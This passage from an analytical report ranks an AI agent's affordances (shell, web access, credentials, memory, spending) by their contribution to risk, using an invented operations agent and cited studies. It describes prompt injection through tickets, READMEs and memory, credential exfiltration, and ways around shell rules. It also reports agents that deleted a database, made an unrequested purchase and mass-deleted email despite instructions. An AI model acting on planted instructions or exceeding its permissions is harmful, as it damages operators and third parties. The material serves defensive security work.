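# Ranking AI agent affordances by their contribution to risk

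## What is being ranked, and what counts as a contribution to risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, gives the usual description of an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The model alone produces only text. Whether that text leads to a repaired server, a deleted database or an unwanted purchase depends on what the scaffolding connects the model to, such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a web browser, passwords or a budget.

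People try to rank these connections by risk because whoever deploys the agent can grant or withdraw each one separately. A company that cannot secure everything at once needs to know which connection to restrict first, and an auditor who receives a ranking needs a way to check whether its order is right. The order depends on which harm the author had in mind, what triggers that harm, and what else the agent can reach, but a bare list omits this information.

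### Affordance, permission, capability and autonomy level

The usual word for such a connection is affordance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines affordances as the resources and opportunities in an AI system's environment through which the system can affect the world. Examples include internet access and the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. The definition comes from an earlier Apollo paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), which recommends an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand what a system can reach.

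Stix and colleagues define permissions as the authorizations under which a system may exercise its capabilities through those affordances. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish. Another may have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it has no connection to the site. An entry such as "database access" is too coarse to rank because reading a table and deleting it use the same affordance under two different permissions, and only deleting can wipe out a company's records.

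In ranking affordances, it seems safest to count as permissions only those limits that software outside the model enforces, because instructions and training make an unwanted action less likely but don't prevent it. Stix and colleagues describe two examples. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions. Both agents had the access they needed to take these actions, and only instructions or training discouraged them.

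Capability means what the system can do under ideal conditions, with sufficient resources and with users who know how to get the best out of it. Sharkey and colleagues divide the idea further:

- Absolute capabilities cover everything the system could do given any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities cover what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A model without an internet connection may be absolutely capable of browsing the web and contextually incapable of it.
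- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

Some affordances let an agent gain others, which complicates any ranking. An agent that can create cloud accounts or change its own settings may have more affordances next week than it has today, and a ranking of its current affordances will leave out the new ones.

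Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal". Attaching a browser to a model, for example, does not change its absolute capabilities. But risk depends on both. Shell access adds little risk if the model cannot string together working commands, and considerably more if it can. A ranking therefore applies to a particular model and has to be redone when a stronger one replaces it.

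The autonomy level is how far the agent acts without human direction or approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability and from the choice of tools. They define five levels by the user's role, which goes from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. An agent that can call only a calculator may run in the background all day with nobody watching, which is high autonomy, while another with dozens of tools may stop for feedback at every step. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high autonomy score may only mean that the model is good at its tasks.

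*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, uses these terms differently. It classes running code as a capability and the agent's components, such as its tools and memory, as affordances.

### The operations agent

The worked examples all use the same invented agent, which has a fixed set of affordances. It works for a company that runs an online service, and its job is to read complaints, find the faults behind them and ship fixes.

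| Affordance | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|
| Support tickets | Read them |
| The web | Read pages |
| Shell | Run commands |
| Cloud deployment credentials | Deploy to production without human sign-off |
| Notes | Keep them from one session to the next |
| Spending allowance | Buy cloud capacity, up to $500 a month |
| Its own configuration | Edit it |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that constitute the model) | Nothing: it cannot read them |

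The deployment row combines three things that the company could change separately. The credentials are the affordance, the right to use them on the live service is a permission, and the absence of sign-off belongs to the autonomy level. The company could, for example, restore sign-off without removing the credentials. The first two rows matter because they bring in text that the company does not control, written by customers in the tickets and by strangers on the web pages.

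### Harms and causes

Three kinds of harm come up most often in discussions of agents. Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data or model weights out of the system that holds them. Sabotage is damage to the systems the agent works on, such as a corrupted database or an outage. Misuse here means the use of the agent's resources for a purpose its operator would refuse, such as fraud or an attack on a third party.

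Each of these can start in several ways. A malicious user may ask for it. An outsider with no account may plant instructions where the agent will read them. The agent may make a mistake, as with the deleted database. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an objective its developers did not intend.

The outsider's method is prompt injection, which explains much of the worry about what agents read. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate instructions from content. If somebody files a support ticket containing a paragraph addressed to the agent, and the agent treats that paragraph as a request from its user, the author of the ticket is now directing a system that holds deployment credentials. Indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in retrieved content, resembles older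 attacks on databases, which also pass commands off as data. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, therefore went a little far when it told NIST that indirect prompt injection has no analog in conventional security. But a database query has a formal grammar, which ordinary prose lacks, and a programmer can use it to keep data and commands apart.

Published lists of causes differ in what they leave out. NIST asked for comment on three kinds of risk: attacks through adversarial data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. It explicitly excluded people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. That limit was reasonable for a notice about agent security, but a ranking based on the list would omit malicious users and so underrate the affordances they would want most.

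The choice of harm and cause can reorder a list completely. Take a cut-down version of the operations agent that reads tickets and the web, holds the deployment credentials and has the spending allowance, but has no shell. Keep the tickets fixed and rank the other three affordances:

| Harm and cause | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, through a mistake | Deployment credentials | Spending allowance | Web reading |
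| Outage, through an outsider's prompt injection | Deployment credentials | Web reading | Spending allowance |
| Theft of customer details in the tickets, through an outsider's prompt injection | Web reading | Deployment credentials | Spending allowance |

These rankings are judgments, and a reader may disagree with one or two of them. A faulty deployment can take the service down, which buying capacity is very unlikely to do. Web reading comes last in the first row because an agent that can look up documentation probably makes fewer errors, so web access may even lower the risk. When an outsider is involved, any page the agent visits could contain planted instructions, so web reading moves above the allowance, although the harm is still an outage. In the third row, the harm is the theft of customer details. These are already in the tickets, so a thief has little need for the credentials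 and mainly needs an outbound channel, meaning any route by which the agent can send data out of its environment. Web access provides one, because requesting a page also sends information to whoever runs the site. A thief could also publish the details through a deployment, but that would be clumsier and much easier to notice.

### Contribution to risk

Let S stand for the set of affordances that the agent has apart from the one in question, *a*. Let R stand for expected harm: the probability of each harm in view, multiplied by its size, and added up over a stated period. The contribution of *a* is then

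R(S with *a*) − R(S without *a*).

The model, the permissions, the autonomy level and the safeguards stay the same on both sides, so that the difference reflects the affordance alone.

An affordance has no single contribution to risk, because its contribution depends on S. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much web access's contribution can vary. The harm is again an outsider stealing customer details from tickets. The theft requires both access to the tickets and an outbound channel. If both are present, the expected loss is $12,000 a year. If either is missing, the loss is zero. A second outbound channel does not increase the loss, since the thief needs only one.

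| Other affordances (S) | R without web access | R with web access | Contribution of web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tickets | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Tickets, and a shell that can open network connections | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

In the first row, there is nothing to steal. In the second, web access completes a harm path, meaning a sequence of steps that leads to a harm and the affordances each step needs. In the third, the path was already complete. If a company tests its restrictions one at a time on the agent in the last row, it will find that removing either the web or the shell changes nothing. It might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would end the risk.

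The opposite error, overcounting, is just as easy to make. For the agent in the second row, removing either the web or the tickets saves $12,000. Adding the two figures gives $24,000 of risk for an agent that carries only $12,000.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to get a single number for each affordance. It averages each item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. For the tickets, the web and the shell, it gives $8,000, $2,000 and $2,000, which add up to the right total. It divides responsibility among affordances fairly, but it is less useful for deciding what to restrict. An operator has one agent with one actual S, and an average over sets that nobody has deployed can differ greatly from the effect of the next restriction.

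In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) formally proves the first half of this argument. He models an agentic system as a network of rules, each of which produces its result only when all its preconditions are present. He calls the preconditions capabilities, though many of them are tools and would count as affordances here. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome separately can then reach it by pooling their capabilities. The smallest example needs only two preconditions and one outcome. Checking components one by one therefore cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Spera concedes that the phenomenon is not new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades.

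He also found at least one such joint precondition in 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks. The sequences were ordinary tasks, not attacks, and Spera works for a company with a provisional patent on the method, so the figure is better evidence that tools often depend on one another than of how often they combine dangerously. The framework also deals mainly with which outcomes an agent can reach, and by that measure an extra affordance never makes an agent safer, because it can only add outcomes. But an affordance can reduce expected harm, and so make a negative contribution to risk, as when access to documentation prevents a bad deployment.

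Nobody has measured R for an agent of this kind, and Stix and colleagues state that they offer no quantitative estimate of risk. In practice, the formula serves to make a ranking's assumptions explicit. Someone who ranks the shell first should be able to name the harm, the cause and the set S for which it comes first.

### Least privilege

One rule for restricting access requires no ranking. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its design principles for secure systems. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. If the operations agent can do its work without editing its own configuration, the company should remove that access, wherever it ranks.

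The principle has carried over to agents with little dispute. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that when NIST asked for comments in 2026, least privilege across tools, programming interfaces and code execution was among the most repeated requests. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's overview by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

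One likely reason is that the 1975 rule depends on somebody knowing in advance what the job requires. A payroll program does the same thing every month, but the operations agent learns its job only when it opens each ticket. One ticket may need a configuration change and another only a reply, so permissions that cover every ticket will be broader than most tickets need. Least privilege also doesn't rank the affordances that the agent does need. The company cannot remove the shell, the credentials or the tickets without giving up the agent, so it has to compare how much risk each one adds.

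## Code execution, internet access and credentials

Ranking starts with a list of what the agent can access. The agent's tool list, meaning the names and descriptions of tools that the scaffolding passes to the model, is a poor inventory because an auditor can learn very little from a tool's name about what the tool can access when it runs. For the operations agent, the tool list would contain a shell, a web reader, a deployment tool and a few others.

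### Listing what the agent can reach

A shell command run by an agent can normally read any file its user account can read, open any network connection the machine allows, and use any passwords or keys it finds. Many keys are stored in environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to each program it starts. The agent has all this access without anyone granting each part individually. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of where it runs, whether or not its task requires it.

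*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that resembles the operations agent. It needs a shell to analyse code, run tests and write documentation. It runs in a container, an isolated compartment of a machine with its own files, and the container's environment variables hold keys to other services. The container can also reach internal services over the network and write to a shared filesystem. An auditor reading the tool list would see the shell but not the keys, the network access or the shared files.

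Goel then supposes that an attacker plants instructions in a project's README, its introductory document, suggesting commands to run during the analysis. The agent runs them, the commands inherit the keys, and an outbound request sends the keys to the attacker. The attack exploits no software bug, so patching would not stop it.

An agent can also have authority indirectly, through other systems it can trigger. In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but can start CI/CD workflows, the automated pipelines that test and release code. Those workflows run outside the sandbox, with production credentials and permission to deploy. An inventory limited to the sandbox would omit the agent's ability to start them, which is the most powerful thing it can do.

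*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of pairs of operation and resource that it can bring about, either directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. An inventory of these pairs has entries specific enough to rank, such as "delete files on the shared drive", instead of "shell", which could mean almost anything.

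The inventory also goes out of date. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to an agent. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that the official server for the code-hosting site GitHub offered over 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and that almost all applications that use MCP switch on new tools as soon as a server adds them, without asking the user. The software behind the tools can change too. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups on GitHub and found that 9.8% of them, and 24.5% of those with any MCP configuration, named an MCP package without fixing its version.

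*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, lists nine "capability surfaces", the resources that an agent may affect through its tools. These serve as a checklist for the inventory and are applied here to the operations agent, with some guesses where its specification lacks details.

| Capability surface | What the operations agent can probably reach | In its specification? |
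|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Every file that the shell's account can read or change | No |
| Shell and processes | Any command that the account may run | Yes |
| Network | Web pages and, through the shell, perhaps internal services and outside addresses | Partly |
| Browser | Web pages, and logged-in sessions if the company supplies them | Partly |
| Credentials | The deployment credentials, and any other keys on the machine | Partly |
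| Cloud resources | The live service, and new capacity | Yes |
| Code repositories and CI/CD | The service's source code | No |
| Memory stores | Its notes | Yes |
| Physical actuators | Nothing | Not applicable |

The repository row shows an omission that is easy to overlook. The specification mentions only deployment, but an agent that ships fixes also has to change source code somewhere. The checklist has gaps too, with no entry for money, the agent's own configuration or model weights. Using both the checklist and the company's own list is safer than relying on either alone.

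The company can't fill in the middle column from published tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked ten agent security benchmarks and found none that measures whether an agent's tool use exceeds its declared scope. The company therefore has to inspect the environment itself, using the account the agent runs under.

The same questions apply to every affordance on the list: what it makes possible, how bad the worst outcome is, whether anyone can undo that outcome, and what else the agent would need to cause it.

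### Code execution

A shell, or any tool that runs code the agent has written, can do whatever a program on that machine can do, so it can often recreate a tool that the operator has withheld. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that restricting the web tool alone does not prevent network access, because a shell offers other programs that fetch pages. Blocking those programs by name is also unreliable. A shell rule in Claude Code matches the text of a command, and the same program can be started in other ways, so Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Broad permissions have a similar weakness, because a rule that allows any use of Python does not limit which Python program runs, as Kapner and colleagues point out.

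As in the earlier ticket-theft example, a web reader adds little to a shell that can open network connections. A company could therefore restrict most of an agent's other tools and gain very little if it left such a shell available.

Tools with harmless names can also execute code. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,237 (48%) call system interfaces, a category that includes starting other programs. These calls don't necessarily let an agent choose which program starts, but an auditor should still inspect the code of tools such as document converters and publishing tools before recording that an agent cannot run code.

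The worst outcome depends almost entirely on the agent's environment. In a container with no keys, no network and only a copy of the data, the agent can ruin the container and waste computing time, unless it finds a flaw in the container software. On a server with production keys, it could delete a customer database. In a small experiment by Goel with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, secrets stored in the environment leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, they leaked in none, and the agent still finished its task every time. Zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in four, but the direction of the result is hard to doubt because an agent can't leak secrets that aren't in its environment.

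Whether the company can undo the damage also depends on the agent's environment. It can rebuild a container, but it can restore deleted files only if it has backups, preferably ones the agent's account cannot delete. It cannot take back data that a command has sent out.

Code execution needs no other affordance to run, but it can do serious harm only if the agent can reach something valuable. The strongest control is therefore a boundary around the environment. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, Claude Code checks permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start, regardless of what the command does. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in file reader, which does not run through the shell and needs its own rules.

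Two agents with a "shell" on their tool lists may deserve very different ranks, because products differ a good deal in how they restrict the agent. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode ships with no operating-system isolation. By default, it allows actions inside the project folder and asks before the agent touches outside folders or the files where programmers usually keep secrets.

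A powerful tool can still add risk when the agent has a simpler one for the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on simulated tasks, 544 in total, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but errors changed their behaviour. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in 5 cases, did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The errors were temporary connection failures that more privilege would not have fixed. An agent that debugs a failing service will meet many such errors, so it seems unwise to leave a shell in place on the assumption that the agent will rarely use it.

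### Internet access

Internet access combines two affordances that deserve separate ranks. Reading brings in text that strangers wrote. Sending lets data and requests out.

Reading outsiders' text exposes the agent to prompt injection. If the agent can only read, an injection can at worst cause a wrong answer or wasted work, because planted instructions can do further harm only through whatever else the agent can access. Removing the operations agent's web reader would close only one of two routes for injection, since support tickets also contain text from outsiders.

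Withdrawing an agent's web access does not undo its earlier exposure to untrusted content. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses the permission it used to fetch it. Under their proposed scheme, a session that has read untrusted content counts as exposed until someone discards the whole context, even if the agent gave up web access long before. Discarding the context may not be enough if the agent keeps notes between sessions.

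Controls on what an agent reads help somewhat. For most pages that Claude Code fetches, a separate model call reads the page and passes on an answer, so the main agent does not see the raw text. Hidden instructions could still influence that answer. In another part of his experiment, Goel filtered files that contained planted instructions. Unsafe behaviour fell from nine runs in ten to five in ten, a much smaller reduction than he got by removing secrets from the environment. He attributes this to hostile instructions being hard to distinguish from legitimate material when both concern the same task.

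An agent that can read from the internet can download programs as well as text, but it can run those programs only if it also has a way to execute code, such as a shell. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the January 2026 compromise of the coding assistant Cline began with a planted instruction to install a package.

Sending has a more severe worst case. If customer records leave the company, the leak cannot be undone. An agent could also attack somebody else's website or send fraudulent messages in the company's name. An attack on a third party needs only a capable model and a route to the target, so it is possible even when the agent has no access to data worth stealing. Discussions of sending most often group it with private data and untrusted text, the combination in Simon Willison's three-part rule for data theft.

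An agent that can read web pages can also send data out through its requests, so an operator who wants to allow only reading has to limit where those requests can go. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists research agents that can connect to any outside domain as a common example of excessive permission. The limit also has to cover the shell. Anthropic recommends a sandbox with a list of permitted network destinations wherever the restriction must hold, because rules that look for web addresses in a command's text are easy to bypass by accident. Even with a short list, the agent may still be able to send data out if one of the permitted sites lets anyone publish on it.

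Whether reading from the internet or sending data to it adds more risk depends on the harm. If the company fears theft, limiting where the agent can send data helps more than limiting what it reads, and the agent can still use the documentation sites. An outsider could also cause an outage by planting text for the agent to read. Sending contributes almost nothing to that risk, because the damage happens inside the company.

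### Credentials

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or access token, that a service accepts as proof of identity. The service normally checks only the credential, so an agent that holds one and follows planted instructions acts with the full authority of the credential's owner, and its actions may look like ordinary use in the logs.

Counting an agent's credentials is a poor way to judge them, because one may grant far more access than another. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an access token of an older, broad type. Its user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code). The task needs two read-only tools on that repository. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work on every repository the user can access. (The total of 40 is well below the 90 mentioned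 earlier, probably because the server's version or settings differ.) A token limited to reading that one repository would be enough for this task, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Because the right scope changes from task to task, a company that dislikes reissuing tokens will tend to issue a broad one.

Letting the model choose the scope of access can break the work without making it safe. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a separate evaluation of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which the models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need.

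Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights for what a grant of access allows: 1 for reading, 3 for writing, and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. Suppose one agent has eight read-only grants and another has a single administrative grant. Their totals are

8 × 1 = 8 and 1 × 9 = 9,

so the agent with one grant has more power. The weights are illustrative and do not estimate losses. They also deliberately ignore confidentiality, which the scheme handles separately. Reading a public page and reading a customer's home address both count as 1. A company that borrowed the weights and nothing else would badly underrate read access to support tickets.

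The high weight for administration makes sense because an administrator can often create new accounts and keys. If an agent, or an attacker directing it, creates some, they keep working after the company revokes the original credential, and the company has to find them all. This ability to grant further access may be the best single reason to rank a credential higher.

A credential's lifetime matters for a similar reason. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Parkinson and colleagues propose granting extra authority for short periods, after which it expires automatically. Existing tool connections offer little help with this. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), MCP itself defines no way to revoke a permission after the user has granted it, or to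 limit consent to particular parameters of a call.

At worst, a credential can be used to do anything its owner could do. An attacker who has copied a key can use it from another machine, even after the company has switched the agent off. Revoking the key makes every copy useless but doesn't undo what the attacker has already done. Deleting the key from a file does even less, because copies elsewhere still work. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. They found that secrets removed from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

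To use a credential, the agent needs a tool that presents it to the service or a shell with a network connection, but it doesn't need to see the secret. The central point of *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) is that what an attacker can reach depends on where the credential is when the call is made. If a separate vault attaches the key to the agent's requests, the key never enters the model's context, and the agent cannot repeat it to anyone. This would prevent many accidental leaks. Of the 1,371 issues that Chen, Zhang and colleagues class as vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from ordinary debugging messages, which agent software feeds back into the model's context. But a vault does not stop a misled agent from requesting a harmful action that its credential permits.

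Harm of this kind can also occur without an outsider. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her own OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it start mass-deleting her email, which required only control of her mailbox.

### How common is excess access?

Several groups have tried to measure how common broad permissions or exposed credentials are in agent software. Their figures range from about 3% to over 50%, mostly because they counted different things.

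| Source | Sample | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,562 MCP applications from one marketplace | Automated analysis of source code | 56% use network interfaces, 48% system interfaces, 24% file interfaces |
| Kapner and colleagues | 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories | Automated scan of configuration files, with model and human review | 2.5% declare broad permission to execute commands; 3.8% approve broad tool use by a skill in advance |
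| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 17,022 skills, a random 10% of one marketplace | Code analysis, then runs in a sandbox with fake credentials | 520 skills (3.1%) leak credentials |
| GitGuardian | MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub | Search for secrets, with validity checks | 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117 were valid |
| GitGuardian | 6,943 machines that an attack had compromised | Analysis of the stolen data | 33,185 unique secrets |

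Li and colleagues' high figures are weak evidence that applications have more access than they need, because the scan could not tell necessary use from unnecessary use. A weather application, for example, has to use the network. Kapner and colleagues' low figures are limited evidence that excess access is rare. They counted declarations in configuration files, in repositories that mostly advertise or distribute agent tools, and state that they did not measure permissions at run time. An agent can inherit a production key from its environment without any line in a configuration file, so the 2.5% would not include this ambient authority.

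The study of skills is the easiest to generalise because Chen, Zhang and colleagues drew a random sample. If the sample's 3.1% rate holds across the marketplace's 170,226 skills, roughly 5,200 leak credentials. In sandbox tests, the leaks in 89.6% of the affected skills were exploitable. Only 83 of the 520 affected skills were built to be malicious, so most of them leak credentials through carelessness.

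GitGuardian's data on compromised machines comes closest to measuring which credentials an agent might reach through shell access. The machines held almost five unique secrets each on average, and 59% of them were CI/CD runners, which execute automated workflows. They were all compromised in one attack, so they are not a random sample, and some of the secrets had probably expired. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, a company that has never checked its build servers for secrets would probably find some.

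Software had excess access long before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite research that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Most of these extra privileges do no harm for years because an ordinary workflow never uses them. An agent may try to use them if an error message or text from a stranger prompts it to.

### Ranking code execution against credentials

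One argument for ranking code execution first is that it defeats other restrictions. Withholding a web reader or a file tool achieves little if the agent has an unrestricted shell, and the shell also gives the agent access that nobody documented. The company cannot be sure what the worst outcome is, so ranking the shell first is a sensible response to not knowing the environment.

The argument for ranking credentials above code execution is that a shell in an empty container can run any command but reach nothing of value, while a credential gives access to something valuable by design. Many harmful actions, such as deleting emails, don't need a shell. A stolen key also keeps working outside the company's systems, where a sandbox has no effect.

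These arguments differ mainly in what they assume about the shell's surroundings, which the operations agent's specification doesn't describe. The shell might run in a clean container while a separate tool holds the deployment credentials, or everything might run on an ordinary server with other keys on it and an open network connection.

| Restriction | Clean container | Ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
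| Remove the shell | Removes little risk, because commands had little to reach | Puts the other keys, the internal services and one outbound channel out of reach |
| Remove the deployment credentials | Ends the agent's direct access to the live service | May change little, if another key on the server also reaches the live service |

In the clean container, credentials add the most to the risk of an outage, whether a mistake or an outsider causes it. Neither credentials nor the shell adds much there to the risk of someone stealing the customer details in the tickets, because the data can already leave through the web reader. On the ordinary server, the shell adds the most to the risk of most harms.

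An agent with deployment credentials can run code on the live service, with whatever access that service has. If the operations agent lost its shell, it could still run code there, which is more dangerous than running it in the shell. A ranking that puts "code execution" first should therefore count deployment as a form of it, which for this agent moves the credentials back near the top.

On an ordinary server, the company can reduce the risk by moving the shell into a clean container before it removes either affordance. In Goel's test, removing secrets from the environment added 23 seconds to the measured running time, compared with 3,219 seconds for filtering planted instructions. However, his agent had no legitimate use for those secrets, and a real operations agent may need some of them to find a fault. If the company cannot determine which keys are on the machine, it should restrict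 the shell first.

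## Memory, spending authority, self-modification and model weights

Besides using its shell and credentials, the operations agent can keep notes, spend money and edit its own configuration. Much of the risk from these affordances appears later or through something else the agent can reach, so a text note or a $500 monthly allowance can look less risky than it is. Access to model weights, which the operations agent doesn't have, is mainly a concern for companies that develop models.

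### Persistent memory

A language model by itself retains nothing from one session to the next. Persistent memory is software that saves facts, preferences or summaries and later adds the relevant ones to the model's context. It lets the operations agent recall that a fault has come up before and how the agent fixed it.

Notes also let an outsider's text take effect long after the agent read it. Suppose a ticket on Monday claims that company staff normally send diagnostic files to a certain outside address. The agent closes the ticket and records the practice in its notes. On Thursday it investigates another customer's fault, loads the notes and sends the files to that address. A filter that checked only Thursday's tickets would find nothing suspicious.

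This delay can defeat a defence that keeps untrusted text away from powerful affordances. A company might supply deployment credentials only in sessions that read no tickets or web pages. If those sessions load notes from sessions that do, an outsider's instruction can still reach the credentials. Memory adds less risk for an agent that reads tickets and deploys in the same session, because an outsider could already cause the harm directly. In either case, the worst outcome depends on the most powerful action available in any later session.

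*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents act on a note like this, using 104 tasks in which the agent's memory already contained a harmful rule. Each rule applied when the user mentioned an innocent-sounding phrase, such as a standard testing procedure, and the user's request included that phrase. The agents ran in isolated containers with working tools, so the researchers could check what happened to files, processes and network connections.

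Across twelve models, the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an average of about 42%. Ten of the twelve exceeded 35%. When the harmful instructions were in emails, web pages and other outside content, the same models averaged 9%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Li and colleagues' explanation that agents tend to trust their own memory. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the results, which is a weakness of the test. The next-best model had a rate of 26.0%, and favouritism probably doesn't completely explain a gap that large, since the judge had records of what each agent had done.

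An attacker must first get the rule into memory, a step that *AgentCanary*'s memory tasks skip. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence on six models. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and uses it to plant a false memory about the user. When the planted memory concerned an agent's actions and the model itself decided what to save, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 6.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 97.0%. The other four models fell in between. The researchers had optimised the attack text used for these figures by repeated trial. A simpler attack, disguised as a user review, succeeded in 0% to 59.5% of cases.

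The researchers then tested the later steps separately, with the false memory already in the store. They also calculated a success rate for the whole sequence.

| Step | Later task related to the false memory | Unrelated later task |
|---|---|---|
| Software retrieves the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent acts on it once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Whole sequence, including storage | 3–66% | 0–5% |

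Models differ mostly in whether they store the false memory in the first place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored it, but in related tasks the model acted on the memory 60% of the time once it was in context. Controls on what enters memory therefore look more promising than relying on the model to question its notes later. Instructions alone are unreliable. An optimised warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, cut storage of the action-related memories to 2.5% or less for every model, but the rate for Kimi-K2.6 rose to 37.5% when Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the attack to the warning.

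They also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. All 25 had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is. Microsoft (2026) reports numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, through links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. These attempts were meant to promote products and may not have succeeded, but they show that the method is now used outside research.

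Undoing the damage from a malicious instruction is harder than deleting one note. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a malicious instruction to a single tool result in the first session, then followed an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna through ordinary tasks with five memory systems. When they tailored the instruction to the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 30% to 71% of task sequences, depending on the system.

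The instruction also spread, because an agent that acts on a bad note may record what it did and repeat the instruction in the new note. In 37% to 63% of cases where a later session retrieved the malicious content, at least some of it came from these later notes. Deleting the original note would have left those copies in place. Restoring the whole memory from a date before the attack would be safer, but the company would have to know that date and would lose every useful note made since. It would help to record which session wrote each note and what outside text that session had read.

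A long history of harmless notes offers some protection, because it makes the agent less likely to retrieve the malicious one. After Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier sessions, the agent pursued the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. This setup is probably closer to the situation of an operations agent with months of notes. Even so, with one memory system, Memora, 45% of the sequences contained at least one successful attack, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tasks.

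### Spending authority

A spending allowance lets an agent buy what it needs without waiting for a person. The allowance also caps the direct loss. At $500 a month, the operations agent can waste at most $6,000 in a year, even if nobody notices.

That bound holds only if something outside the agent refuses any payment above the limit. A budget tool that only sends alerts doesn't do this. A limit inside the agent's own software also fails if an attacker copies the card details and uses them elsewhere. *Capability Risks*, a list from Singapore's GovTech agency, includes unauthorised transactions and the theft of transaction credentials among the risks of letting agents do business. A limit enforced by the bank or the cloud provider covers both.

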